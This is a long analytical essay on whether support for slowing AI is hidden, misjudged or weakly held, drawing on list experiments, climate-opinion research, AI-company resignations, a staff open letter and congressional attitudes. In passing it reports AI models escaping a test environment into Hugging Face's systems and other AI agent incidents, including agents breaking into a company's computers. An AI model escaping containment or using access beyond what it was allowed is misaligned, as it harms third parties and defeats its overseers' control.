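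A list experiment protects people without requiring them to trust a promise of confidentiality. Researchers show a random half of the sample three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half also sees a fourth, such as "The government should slow the development of AI." Nobody can tell whether a person in that half who answered "two" was counting the AI statement. Suppose the first group agrees with 1.30 statements on average and the second with 1.90. Random assignment makes the groups alike in their views of the three harmless statements, so the extra 0.60 must come from the fourth, which means 60% of people agree with it.

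Suppose the researchers also ask the first group directly, and 64% agree. The direct question would seem to overstate support by 4 points. But list experiments are imprecise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the other items add noise. For a list experiment with 2,000 people, Blair and colleagues put the standard error at about 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The margin of error on the 4-point gap would be almost 9 points, so the result would be consistent with the public exaggerating its support by 13 points or hiding 5 points of it. A list experiment needs about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

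The method can also have problems that a larger sample does not fix. People who agree with all four statements, or with none, reveal their views. Some respondents miscount or pick a number that sounds reasonable. The atlas found only two studies that checked list experiments against known facts about each respondent, and in both the direct question was more accurate. In one, the Ugandan tax study, the list method falsely suggested evasion more often than the direct question did.

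### What list experiments found in wartime Russia

Russia in 2022 is a useful comparison because its citizens had reason to fear giving the wrong answer. *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) reports a list experiment run on April 4, about six weeks into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with 3,000 Russians recruited from Toloka, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The three control items were monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage, and state measures to prevent abortion. The fourth item was "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine".

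When asked directly, 68% said they supported those actions, but the list experiment put support at 53%. If that estimate is right, 47% did not support the war, and about a third of them said that they did. The gap was concentrated among people who described themselves as unwilling to take risks, 66% of whom expressed support when asked directly, compared with 46% in the list experiment. Among the half who were more willing to take risks, the two methods gave similar results. *Solid support or secret dissent?* (Chapkovski and Schaub, 2022) also reports a second experiment with a smaller gap, in which support was 71% when people were asked directly and 61% on the list.

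Other scholars of Russia have since given reasons to doubt gaps of this size. In a 2022 memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, Timothy Frye and three colleagues described list experiments on support for Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, people shown a list of three other politicians said they supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same list with Putin added said they supported 1.92. The difference put his support at 81%, close to the 86% who backed him when asked directly. In 2020 and 2021, however, the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct ones.

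Frye and his colleagues then tried the method on politicians whom Russians had no reason to fear discussing. Support for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, was 61% when people were asked directly and 39% with the list. For Fidel Castro the figures were 56% and 34%. Russians are unlikely to have faked that much support for either man, so the gaps probably arise because people undercount when a list gets longer, which makes any fourth item look less popular than it is. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues concluded that this flaw probably distorts their estimates for Putin as well.

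The 10 to 15 points of apparent falsification about the war may therefore be partly an error of method. Some of the falsification is probably real, because undercounting alone does not easily explain why the gap was so much larger among cautious people. Polls also miss the views of people who refuse to take part. Re:Russia (2024) reported that Russians disloyal to the regime and the war were two to four times as likely as loyalists to consider it dangerous to take part in polls, and some presumably refuse. Americans who distrust technology may likewise avoid online panels, out of distaste rather than fear, and their absence would make support for slowing AI look lower than it is.

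The most important difference between the two countries is the direction in which fear would push people's answers. Fear in Russia pushes people toward the government's position, and polls there find a majority for it. President Trump opposes a slowdown, so fear of the government would shrink the American majority who think AI is moving too fast rather than create it. Even in Russia, where speaking out can lead to prison, both experiments found that most people who opposed the war when asked privately also said so when asked directly.

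### The test to run on AI

A search found no list experiment on public attitudes to AI policy, though one may exist. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments to study AI, but its respondents are language models. Secret-ballot votes on data centers are a partial substitute, but people may vote against a data center for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI.

A good experiment would need about 8,000 people from a probability-based panel. Each person would see two lists, with the statement about slowing AI added to one at random. This double design roughly halves the variance, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.4 points. Everyone would later answer the same statement as a direct question. To catch the problem that Frye and his colleagues found, a second group of the same size would get a harmless fourth item, such as making daylight saving time permanent. If the list understated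 support for daylight saving by 9 points, a 9-point shortfall on AI would not be evidence that people overstate their support to pollsters.

The sample should include at least 2,000 Republicans and 2,000 people who work in technology, because these groups have the clearest reasons to misreport their views. If some groups overstate their support and others understate it, the errors could cancel out in a national average.

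A list experiment reveals only what people hide from the researchers, so even a perfect one would miss the accountant at the Monday meeting. To detect cases like hers, the study would need some employers to cooperate. With everyone's consent, it would tell a random half of the staff before they answered that their managers would see their names and answers, and let the other half answer anonymously. If the list and the direct question agreed in the national sample, but support for slowing AI was 20 points lower among the named employees than among the anonymous ones, people would be frank with pollsters but guarded at work. A cascade inside those companies would then be possible if the other conditions of Kuran's model also held.

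## Misjudging what other people think

An employee who praises AI at a meeting may be afraid of the manager, or may wrongly think that everyone else's praise is sincere. A belief about what other people believe or want is called a second-order belief. When most members of a group make the same mistake about what most of them think, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain* (Sevincer, Hostlowsky et al., 2026) lists examples from earlier research, including people overestimating others' approval of aggressive behavior and underestimating others' support for gender equality.

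### Wrong about others, or silent

Pluralistic ignorance is a mistake about other people, whereas preference falsification is a choice about what to say. Either can occur without the other. Imagine a town where most adults want AI slowed, including these four:

| Person | What they think others want | What they say in public |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Thinks hardly anyone agrees with her | Writes to the local paper calling for a slowdown |
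| Insurance clerk | Knows his colleagues agree, because they complain about AI at lunch | Praises the new AI system when the director, who sets the bonuses, is in the room |
| Republican volunteer | Thinks nearly all the other volunteers want AI to go faster | Says the same as them at party dinners |
| Retired teacher | Has read the polls and knows that most people agree | Says so at barbecues |

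The nurse misjudges what her neighbors think but doesn't hide her own view. The clerk hides his view but doesn't misjudge anyone else's. The volunteer does both, and the teacher does neither.

If the other volunteers also want AI slowed, a survey of the local party showing this might get the volunteer to speak up. It wouldn't help the clerk, who already knows that his colleagues agree and is worried about his bonus. But the clerk could still be wrong about what would happen if he spoke honestly. *Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri et al., 2025) studies that sort of mistake, which is about the consequences of a view rather than how common it is.

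The two problems also reinforce each other. If every volunteer repeats the party line at dinner, everyone there will seem to believe it. Kuran's cascades start from that situation, so large errors in second-order beliefs about AI would be a reason to take the hidden-support explanation more seriously. They would not prove it, because people can also misjudge each other for more ordinary reasons.

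### How far off people are about climate policy

Climate policy is the best-measured comparison. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119 adults through a nationally representative panel. They asked what percentage of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about climate change, and what percentage supported each of four policies. They compared the guesses with polls that a Yale University program ran that year, using the same survey company and the same policy descriptions. A description that made a policy sound better than it was should therefore have raised both the guesses and the support measured in the polls.

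Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the climate policies, but the average guesses of that support were between 37% and 43%. A carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money returned through tax breaks, had 67% support and an average guess of 37%. Wind and solar projects on public land had 80% support and an average guess of 43%. Between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low, depending on the question. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but Democrats also thought that less than half the country supported each policy. People were no more accurate when they guessed about their own state.

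Sparkman and colleagues found larger errors among people who lived in more conservative states or followed conservative news, although a single survey cannot show that either caused the errors. They also describe an older finding, which may apply to AI, that people's perceptions of public opinion can lag behind actual opinion by decades. This happens especially when opinion has changed recently but policy has not, because nothing visible marks the change.

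Some of the gap may come from different ideas of what counts as support, not from ignorance. A person asked how many Americans would support a carbon tax may picture neighbors who would vote or argue for one, rather than those who would tick a box in a survey. Using the same description in both surveys does not remove that difference.

A later study by Kevin Tiede of the University of Erfurt and two colleagues, published in Nature Climate Change in 2026, offers a more general reason for the low guesses. Its preprint, *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, reports five experiments with 5,081 people. The team ran the surveys in Germany and the United States, as Milligan (2026) describes in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*. In the first survey, 37% of participants said they were willing to donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but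 only 4% donated when they had the chance. Participants guessed that 34% had said yes and that 23% had donated. They were nearly right about what others would say but overestimated the share who donated almost sixfold.

According to the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede's explanation is that people shift extreme numbers toward the center when they estimate any proportion. As a result, they underestimate large majorities and overestimate small minorities.

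A pull toward 50% cannot turn 67% into 37%, because the guess would stay above half. Guesses seem to be pulled toward a lower number. As a rough check, a straight line through the two pairs of numbers from the WWF survey (a true 4% was guessed as 23%, and a true 37% as 34%) would turn a true 69% into a guess of about 45%. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) describes a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and the average guess was 43%. Two points are weak evidence for a line, but the match suggests that people could underestimate a majority by 20 points or more even if no one kept quiet about their views.

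The pattern isn't universal, and people in one country can be nearly right about one climate question and far off on another. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues surveyed 2,801 Germans in September 2021 for *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*. About 60% agreed with a tax on aviation fuel, and the median guess was 53%. For a carbon tax, Germans guessed 47% when the true figure was 41%. Yet in the 125-country survey, Germans underestimated their compatriots' willingness to give up 1% of their income by 28 points.

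### Whether correcting the mistake changes what people do

If people stay inactive because they think they are alone, telling them the truth should lead some of them to act. Tiede's last two experiments tested this. One group learned that 68% of people were willing to contribute 1% of their income, another learned that 4% had donated, and a third received no information. People who heard the 68% figure said they were more willing to donate, but they did not donate more. The 4% figure made no clear difference to willingness or donations.

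Barnfield and colleagues showed half of their respondents a page of real poll results for at least seven seconds. One result was that 78% of Germans backed closing all coal-fired power plants by 2038. Two weeks later, the respondents who had seen the page gave estimates of public support for climate policies that were 2 to 3 points higher than those of people who had not. Among the third who had started with the lowest guesses about a carbon tax, the difference was about 8 points. Their own opinions of the policies didn't change, and neither did their plans to fly less or leave the car at home. At first they thought some of the policies were more likely to become law, but this effect had worn off by the second survey.

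Willingness to speak is the outcome closest to preference falsification. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) told people in 11 countries what share of their compatriots actually believed in human-caused climate change, which people had underestimated by 8 to 21 points. Those who already believed in it became very slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the range of plausible effects included zero. No other measured outcome changed appreciably.

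Why would the truth do so little? Barnfield and colleagues set out three ways in which news of a majority could change what people do:

- It can relieve social pressure, so that people say and do what they already wanted to.
- It can persuade them that acting is worth the trouble because enough others will act too.
- It can persuade them that the majority is probably right.

Only relief from social pressure is part of Kuran's model, and it affects only people who were under pressure. Giving money to WWF in a survey takes no courage. Someone who kept the money because rent was due, or because they doubt that WWF spends it well, still has that reason after learning that 68% of people are willing.

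The second route has a different weakness because agreement does not reliably predict action. Respondents in Tiede's survey already greatly overestimated how many of their peers had donated. If people act only when enough others do, accurate information could discourage them, though the 4% message did not visibly do so.

These null results have limits. A shift of 2 or 3 points in people's picture of their country is a weak test of what a 30-point shift would do. Donations are also private, and Madalina Vlasceanu of Stanford University, who was not involved in Tiede's study, told Milligan that visible behavior such as protesting might do more to move others. Barnfield and colleagues, however, mention an experiment in which American psychology students were more willing to discuss climate change once they believed that their peers shared their views. Powdthavee and Geiger call the evidence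 on correction mixed and say that correction tends to work best where the errors are large. Learning that they are in the majority may make people a little more willing to talk, but there is no sign in these experiments that it leads them to take action that requires money or effort.

### Nobody seems to have asked about AI

A search of published work found no survey that asked people to estimate how many others want AI slowed or regulated, though one may exist. The closest study, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants underestimated how positively others felt about AI, and those who did so were less inclined to adopt it themselves. If the same error extends to policy, Americans may think a slowdown is more popular than it is, the opposite of the mistake about climate.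 But the study was about adopting AI, so it is weak evidence about policy.

In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans and related their support for regulating ChatGPT to the gap between how they saw its influence on themselves and on others. This gap is related to misjudging public opinion, but it doesn't measure what respondents thought other people wanted the government to do.

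Measuring what people think others believe about AI would be cheap. Barnfield and colleagues asked, "What percentage of citizens in Germany do you think agree with the following statements?", and had people answer on a slider from 0 to 100. An American version could ask what percentage of adults would say that AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Individual guesses in Sparkman's survey varied widely, with a standard deviation of roughly 24 points, but even with that much variation, the average of 1,000 guesses would have a margin of error of only about 1.5 points.

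How far people misjudge public opinion on AI depends on which poll question their guesses are compared with. In September 2026, as Hendrix reports, 77% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI companies should stop or slow down developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". In a CBS News poll taken about a week earlier, which did not include that phrase, 55% wanted companies to stop or slow down and 37% wanted them to keep the current pace. Someone who guessed that 60% of adults wanted companies to stop or slow down would be 17 points too low by the Quinnipiac poll and 5 points too high by the CBS poll. Surveys therefore have to ask people to guess the responses to a specific question, and should put that same question to a separate random group of respondents.

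The survey should also ask respondents what they think their friends, coworkers and fellow party members believe about slowing AI. In the CBS poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 68% of Democrats. A Republican who thinks most of the party opposes a slowdown is right by that measure, and might speak up less after hearing the true figure.

To separate ignorance about AI from people's general tendency to guess toward the middle, respondents would also guess the results of unrelated poll questions, a few with majorities of about 64% and a few with minorities of about 8%, the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. The line through Tiede's numbers predicts that people would guess about 43% for a 64% majority. If they did so on every topic, the error on AI would need no special explanation. If they were close on the other topics but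 20 points too low on AI, something would be distorting their view of AI opinion in particular, and silence would be one possible cause.

A second stage would test whether these errors keep people from acting on their support. Researchers would tell a random half of the respondents the true figure, then invite everyone to sign a petition for slowing AI. Half of each group would get a confidential petition, and the other half one that would be published with names in a local newspaper. If the true figure raised signatures only on the published petition, concern about what others might think had kept people from signing. If it raised both equally, it had probably persuaded people that signing was worthwhile or that the majority had a point. With 3,000 people in each of the four groups and about one in ten signing, the study could detect a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points between the figure's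 effects on the two petitions.

### What published polls leave to be discovered

The polls on AI have had plenty of publicity. Fortune ran a national wire story about the AP-NORC result from October, and Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported the same result for a television group whose San Diego station posted the story on its website. AIPI titled its June poll *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

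Publishing poll results does not guarantee that people absorb them. Yale's researchers were publishing their climate polls when Sparkman and colleagues found that most Americans mistook majority support for climate policy for a minority view. Germans who were shown the results on a screen changed their guesses by only a few points. No survey appears to have measured how many people have noticed the AI polls, so the inaction that followed them in 2025 is only limited evidence against a latent cascade.

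Even a reader who remembers the 64% figure knows only part of what would matter in a cascade. The figure covers the whole country, and the volunteer needs to know about the thirty people at the party dinner. Someone who reads a poll alone also can't be sure that the others have read it, or that they would back up the first person to mention it. People in a crowd outside an office get that assurance at once because they can all see each other. A poll on the pace of AI also doesn't measure how many people would do anything about it, and the evidence from climate suggests this is likely to be a small fraction of those who agree.

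So if many people do hide their support, a cascade would have to reveal that particular colleagues or fellow party members are ready to speak, rather than that a national majority exists. A pollster could uncover such readiness too. Suppose a survey of one company's staff found that 70% would sign an open letter if half their colleagues did, and the whole staff saw the result. The 70% could then come forward together, as persons 2 and 3 could have in Kuran's group of ten.

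## Silence among politicians and AI company staff

Fear is a poor explanation for most Americans' silence, but it may better explain the silence of some smaller groups. An engineer at an AI company who speaks out can lose their job and valuable shares, and a Republican in Congress who does so can lose the president's endorsement.

### What company staff stand to lose

When staff resign, shares are the easiest loss to measure. Jacob Coxon, who did research on training AI models, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after four months. Staff must stay six months before any shares become theirs, so Coxon left with none, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Anthropic was then preparing to list on the stock market at a value that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026).

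Contracts have also kept people quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing staff promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms that month. Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, still owns OpenAI shares but criticized both companies, so contracts may now deter people less.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. More recently, OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns,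 Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Staff who can't tell whether colleagues were dismissed for a leak or for an opinion may decide to say less.

People who quit also lose their influence inside the company. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave. But he conceded in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that insiders have far more information and resources for changing things than the public does.

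### Warnings that were already public

Coxon made the most direct claim that insiders hide what they think. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His claim concerns hidden beliefs rather than hidden preferences, because an executive can privately put the chance of disaster at 10% and still want to build faster than everyone else.

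A skeptical commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that Coxon offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples. But Axios' reporters had been talking with dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly "spooked". Within about a day, two team leaders still working at Anthropic backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

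But fear of AI was already fairly public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar public warnings since 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% after leaving Google in May 2023. Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril. Hubinger's figure also had a precedent. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent saw a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, leading to extinction or something similarly bad.

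Hinton is partly a counterexample, because he said he left Google to speak freely, which implies he had held back while there. Others have spoken while still in their jobs. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a globally coordinated way to pause (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Days later, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief executive and chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that the world should be able to slow development "when needed" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

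Coxon's post still reached far more people than the earlier ones, with over 100 million views within days against about 6 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg suggested that public anger about data centers had made people more receptive. He also raised the possibility of an availability cascade, described by Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade changes what people believe, whereas in Kuran's model of revolutions people stop hiding what they already want. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that his colleagues had been hiding their views.

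### What staff may still hold back

The best record of what staff will say under their own names is the statement Pacing the Frontier, published on July 28, 2026. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list from that day, shows 1,134 signers. Coxon and Hubinger both signed by name, six weeks before Coxon resigned.

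Another 267 of the signers, nearly one in four, were anonymous, as one would expect if signing could hurt them. Some may only have wanted to avoid reporters or online abuse. The risk can't have been very high, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement and OpenAI helped shape its wording.

The frontier lab employees' open letter was mildly worded. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argued that the letter went about as far as it could without losing signatures, and that its drafters had deliberately left the full danger vague. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that wants AI development stopped, accused the signers of "softpedaling". The mild wording may be the kind of compromise between honesty and reputation that Rasmusen described in his review of Kuran's book.

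Some signers presumably signed a weaker demand than they wanted. However, 70 of them added public comments, which varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who signed said she was not in favor of stopping. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked with many signers, said they didn't want a pause, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). If Gao could ask for a slowdown under his own name and keep his job, the penalty for that opinion can't have been severe, at least at OpenAI in July.

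Staff may be more likely to hide criticism of their own employer. In September, Coxon complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, which is much harsher than anything in the statement he had signed. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported that he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". He also called OpenAI's culture broken and argued that its habit of releasing systems and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

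Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and condemned it within days of leaving. He may have held that opinion for a long time and kept it to himself, or he may have formed it during the summer, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An essay written after the event can't settle which is true, though emails or notes from before July could.

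Bengio said that for years he minimized colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Unlike someone who hides a concern, a researcher who has persuaded himself there is little to worry about has nothing to reveal when others speak up.

### Why worried people keep building

Most staff who speak this openly keep working, and they cite competition as the reason. Bengio quoted a Time interview in which Coxon said that colleagues had accepted the race as a fact and were trying to make their part of it as safe as possible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the situation "not hypocrisy but a trap".

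Axios compared the race between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company would prefer to race even if all its rivals had stopped, so only enforced rules could end the race. But if each company would prefer to stop once the others had, they are in an assurance game, and a promise that everyone could verify would be enough. Companies in an assurance game could slow down suddenly, each because the others had. From outside, this would look like one of Kuran's cascades, but nobody would have revealed a hidden preference, since the companies already say that they would slow down together.

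AI company staff who call for a slowdown may not mean it. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Pachocki wrote in early September that he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, but Nolan reported that on August 28 OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) points out that he then published a plan to keep building. By early October the chief executives of both companies had told the UN Security Council that AI needed to slow down. Bengio replied that they were not acting like leaders who believed they had a choice.

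If the critics are right, some leaders falsify their preferences in the opposite direction from the one Coxon described, by asking for a slowdown they don't want. But they would act the same way if they did want a slowdown and refused to go first. A verifiable agreement among the companies would distinguish the two cases, because only insincere leaders would refuse to sign it. Coxon's sincerity is easier to judge because he gave up shares he could have received by waiting two more months.

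### What politicians say in private and in public

It is hard to find good evidence that legislators privately want AI slowed but publicly deny it. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI with White House officials, but the officials may have disagreed. Campaigners hear more of what legislators say in private. ControlAI, for example, briefs them on the risk of human extinction from AI. But it has a reason to play up private sympathy, because a cause with secret supporters seems closer to winning. Journalists have a similar but weaker incentive, because a politician's secret fear makes a better story than a stated one.

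Public commitments are easier to check, and these examples all came before Coxon resigned. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In the United States, Sanders (2026) wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on August 10 that they were losing control of their technology. On September 3, the lead sponsors of three state laws on advanced AI called the recent behavior of AI agents "alarming" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

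Some politicians did shift. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell", though that doesn't commit him to a slowdown. Over the summer, Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict data centers, which they had previously welcomed. Lichtenberg reported that public opinion on data centers had gone from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March. The governors changed course a few months after voters did, which looks more like ordinary vote-seeking than revealing a view they had long hidden.

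### What congressional staff think voters care about

A politician who expects an issue to win no votes has little reason to raise it, even if no one would punish them for it. In April 2026 Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, published a survey in which senior Capitol Hill staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to Americans in the midterms.

| Issue in the top three | Democratic staff | Republican staff | Both parties |
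|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| State of the economy | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Health care | 55% | 20% | 37% |
| Immigration | 22% | 14% | 18% |
| AI and data centers | 7% | 5% | 6% |

The two parties' staff gave nearly the same answer on AI, although their leaders disagree about slowing it. The question was about importance, so a staffer could know that most adults think AI is moving too fast and still leave it out of the top three. Leaving it out would be a mistake only if AI swayed more votes than the staffer expected. The survey was also conducted before the summer's AI agent incidents and only weeks after opinion on data centers had turned.

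Studies have found that politicians also misjudge what voters want. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 and compared their guesses with constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans overestimated it the most. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar errors among senior congressional staff. The errors were larger among staffers who relied more on conservative and business groups for information.

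Neither study covered AI. If the pattern carries over, a staffer who hears mostly from technology companies will underestimate how many constituents want AI slowed, and a legislator may keep quiet because they wrongly believe the position is unpopular. Better polling could correct that mistake. It would do much less to get a legislator to speak up if they already know that voters agree but think they will vote on the price of groceries. In Kuran's terms, both legislators are withholding an opinion rather than falsifying one, unless they also speak or vote for faster development.

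### A cascade among insiders alone

Insiders could speak out suddenly even if public opinion did not change, because each person's willingness to do so depends on how many colleagues already have. OpenAI's staff acted this way in November 2023. Within days of the board firing Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to all of them, so signing carried little risk, and each new signature reduced that risk further.

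Nothing similar has happened over the pace of AI. thezvi quoted a count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI company DeepMind had signed Pacing the Frontier, with workforce sizes taken from LinkedIn. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, not cared or never seen it. The total grew steadily, passing 1,300 by September, but there was no cascade. After Amodei agreed with most of what Coxon said, Anthropic's staff had less to fear from repeating it, yet a month later Bengio was still pleading with researchers to leave. If there were a lot of hidden support for slowing AI, it should have begun to show by then. There may still be a smaller group who would quit or demand an immediate halt if enough colleagues did.

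AI company staff could reveal their hidden support for slowing AI through a sealed petition. Each person would sign a strong demand, such as a halt to training the next model, and state what share of colleagues must sign before their own name becomes public. Those shares are the thresholds in Kuran's model.

The House of Representatives already has a similar mechanism, the discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill against the leadership's wishes once 218 of the 435 members have signed. The signatures are public, and the first signers take the greatest risk, so members who privately favored slowing AI could hold out for months and then sign in a rush. Republicans, however, mostly fear President Trump, and his opposition makes signing nearly as risky for the fiftieth Republican as for the first. If he changed his mind, the risk would drop for all of them at once, much as Gorbachev's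 restraint made protest safer across Eastern Europe. Republican legislators therefore have a clearer motive than AI company staff to hide support for slowing AI, although there is little direct evidence that many of them do.

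## Whether the support is weakly held

Some people who want AI slowed may do nothing about it because they hardly have an opinion, not because they are afraid to speak up or mistaken about what their neighbors think. They choose an answer when a pollster asks whether AI is moving too fast, and they might choose another a month later. If most of the 64% in AP-NORC's poll were like this, their inaction would need no further explanation.

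### Answers from people without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this suspicion in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side twice, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse concluded that many respondents had no settled opinion and made up an answer on the spot, which he called a nonattitude.

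If a share *s* of people have an opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random, that result implies that only three people in ten have a real opinion. Half of those answering at random would land on the same side by luck, so *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 0.65, which gives *s* = 0.30. Converse found that a model of this kind almost perfectly fit the answers to one question, on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electricity. He put the share with real opinions on it below 20%. Answers were steadier on matters closer to daily life, such as jobs.

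Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected that people do have steady opinions and that vague survey questions make them look unsteady. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both views, arguing that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues and answer from whichever reasons are on their minds at that moment. For example, a pharmacist who has just read about AI agents breaking into a company's computers might say that AI is moving too quickly. She might say just as sincerely that the pace is about right on an evening when a chatbot has helped her son with his algebra.

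*Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) describes two interviews, about a month apart, in which people answered three policy questions and talked about what came to mind. About two-thirds gave at least one reason on each side of an issue. The questionnaire can also bring a reason to mind. In a Cold War experiment that the paper describes, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% when interviewers first asked about letting American reporters into Russia.

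On this account, a run of alarming news should raise the share who say AI is moving too fast. Yet the share hardly changed during 2026, even after the summer's incidents with AI agents. Perhaps worry was already foremost in most people's minds, or President Trump's arguments against a slowdown offset the news. Either way, the majority's views were steadier than a pure version of the theory predicts.

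### Weak opinions and low priorities

Psychologists use *attitude strength* to mean how long an opinion lasts, how well it resists argument and how much it guides action. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field since a 1995 book edited by Richard Petty and Jon Krosnick, notes that researchers can measure each component of strength either by its structure or by asking people how strong their opinion feels.

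Weak opinions are easy to confuse with strong opinions about a low-priority issue. A school librarian, for example, might have wanted AI slowed since 2023, give the same answer in every survey and be able to rebut arguments about China, but vote on health care in November because her insurance premium has doubled. A roofer might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast because he heard a frightening story on the radio that morning. If neither had ever done anything about AI, their behavior wouldn't distinguish them either, and pollsters would count them the same.

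Research on attitude strength doesn't cleanly separate weak attitudes from low-priority ones. Krosnick and his coauthors treat importance, the significance a person attaches to a matter, as a key predictor of strength. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner 2022) describes importance as reflecting the degree of priority a person gives an attitude. People who care little about AI will therefore tend to have less settled opinions about it. But a person can care about something without ranking it first, and the librarian might call AI very important and her insurance more important still.

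Because the librarian and the roofer are equally inactive, action can't tell them apart. Four other tests can:

- **Stability.** Would the same person give the same answer months later?
- **Wording.** Does the answer survive a change in the question that leaves the proposal the same?
- **Counter-arguments.** Does the person keep the opinion after hearing the best case against it?
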